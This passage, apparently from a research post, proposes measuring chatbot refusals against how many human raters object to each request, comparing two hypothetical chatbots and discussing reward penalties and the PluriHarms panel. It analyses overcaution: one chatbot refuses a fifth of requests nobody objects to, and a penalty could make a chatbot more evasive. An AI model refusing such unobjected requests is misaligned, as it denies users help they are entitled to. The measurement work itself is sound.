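| 20% | 22% | 4% |
| 40% | 25% | 15% |
| 60% | 28% | 40% |
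| 80% | 30% | 65% |
| Average | 25% | 25% |

Chatbot A refuses a fifth of the requests that nobody objects to, while chatbot B mostly refuses requests that a majority considers unacceptable. A benchmark that labelled all 500 requests safe would not show this difference, because both chatbots would have a refusal rate of 25%.

To summarise the plot, let *s* be the share of raters who object to a request and *q* the rate at which the chatbot refuses it. Averaging over requests gives

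$$\text{unwanted refusals} = \mathbb{E}[q(1-s)], \qquad \text{unwanted answers} = \mathbb{E}[(1-q)s]$$

The rates of unwanted refusals and unwanted answers are the chances that a randomly chosen rater would disagree with a refusal or with an answer. They are 14.0% and 29.0% for A, compared with 8.4% and 23.4% for B. B therefore does better on both, despite the equal averages. A developer who considers some harms more serious than others could calculate the rates separately for weapons, privacy and profanity.

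The plot would also help test a reward that uses rater disagreement. Suppose B's developer adds a spread penalty, and refusals rise from 4% to 20% where a fifth of raters object but stay at 1% where nobody does. The new refusals are concentrated on disputed requests, and whether they are needless depends on how much weight the raters who object deserve. If refusals rose equally where nobody objects, the penalty would have made the chatbot more evasive in general. A discount for disputed harm should lower refusals in the disputed rows and leave the 80% row almost unchanged.

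The panel has to be large, or some requests that a minority of people object to would end up in the 0% row. The raters should also be different people from those who trained the reward model, or the test would partly measure how well the chatbot learned the original raters' views.

PluriHarms already has a panel of that size, and because people rated the request, not a particular response, the same ratings work for every chatbot. But only four or five of its prompts come from the two lowest harm levels, so a developer would need to add more requests that nobody disputes are harmless. Some people might give a request a harm score of 60 out of 100 and still want the chatbot to answer it, so a new panel should also be asked whether answering is acceptable and whether refusing is.
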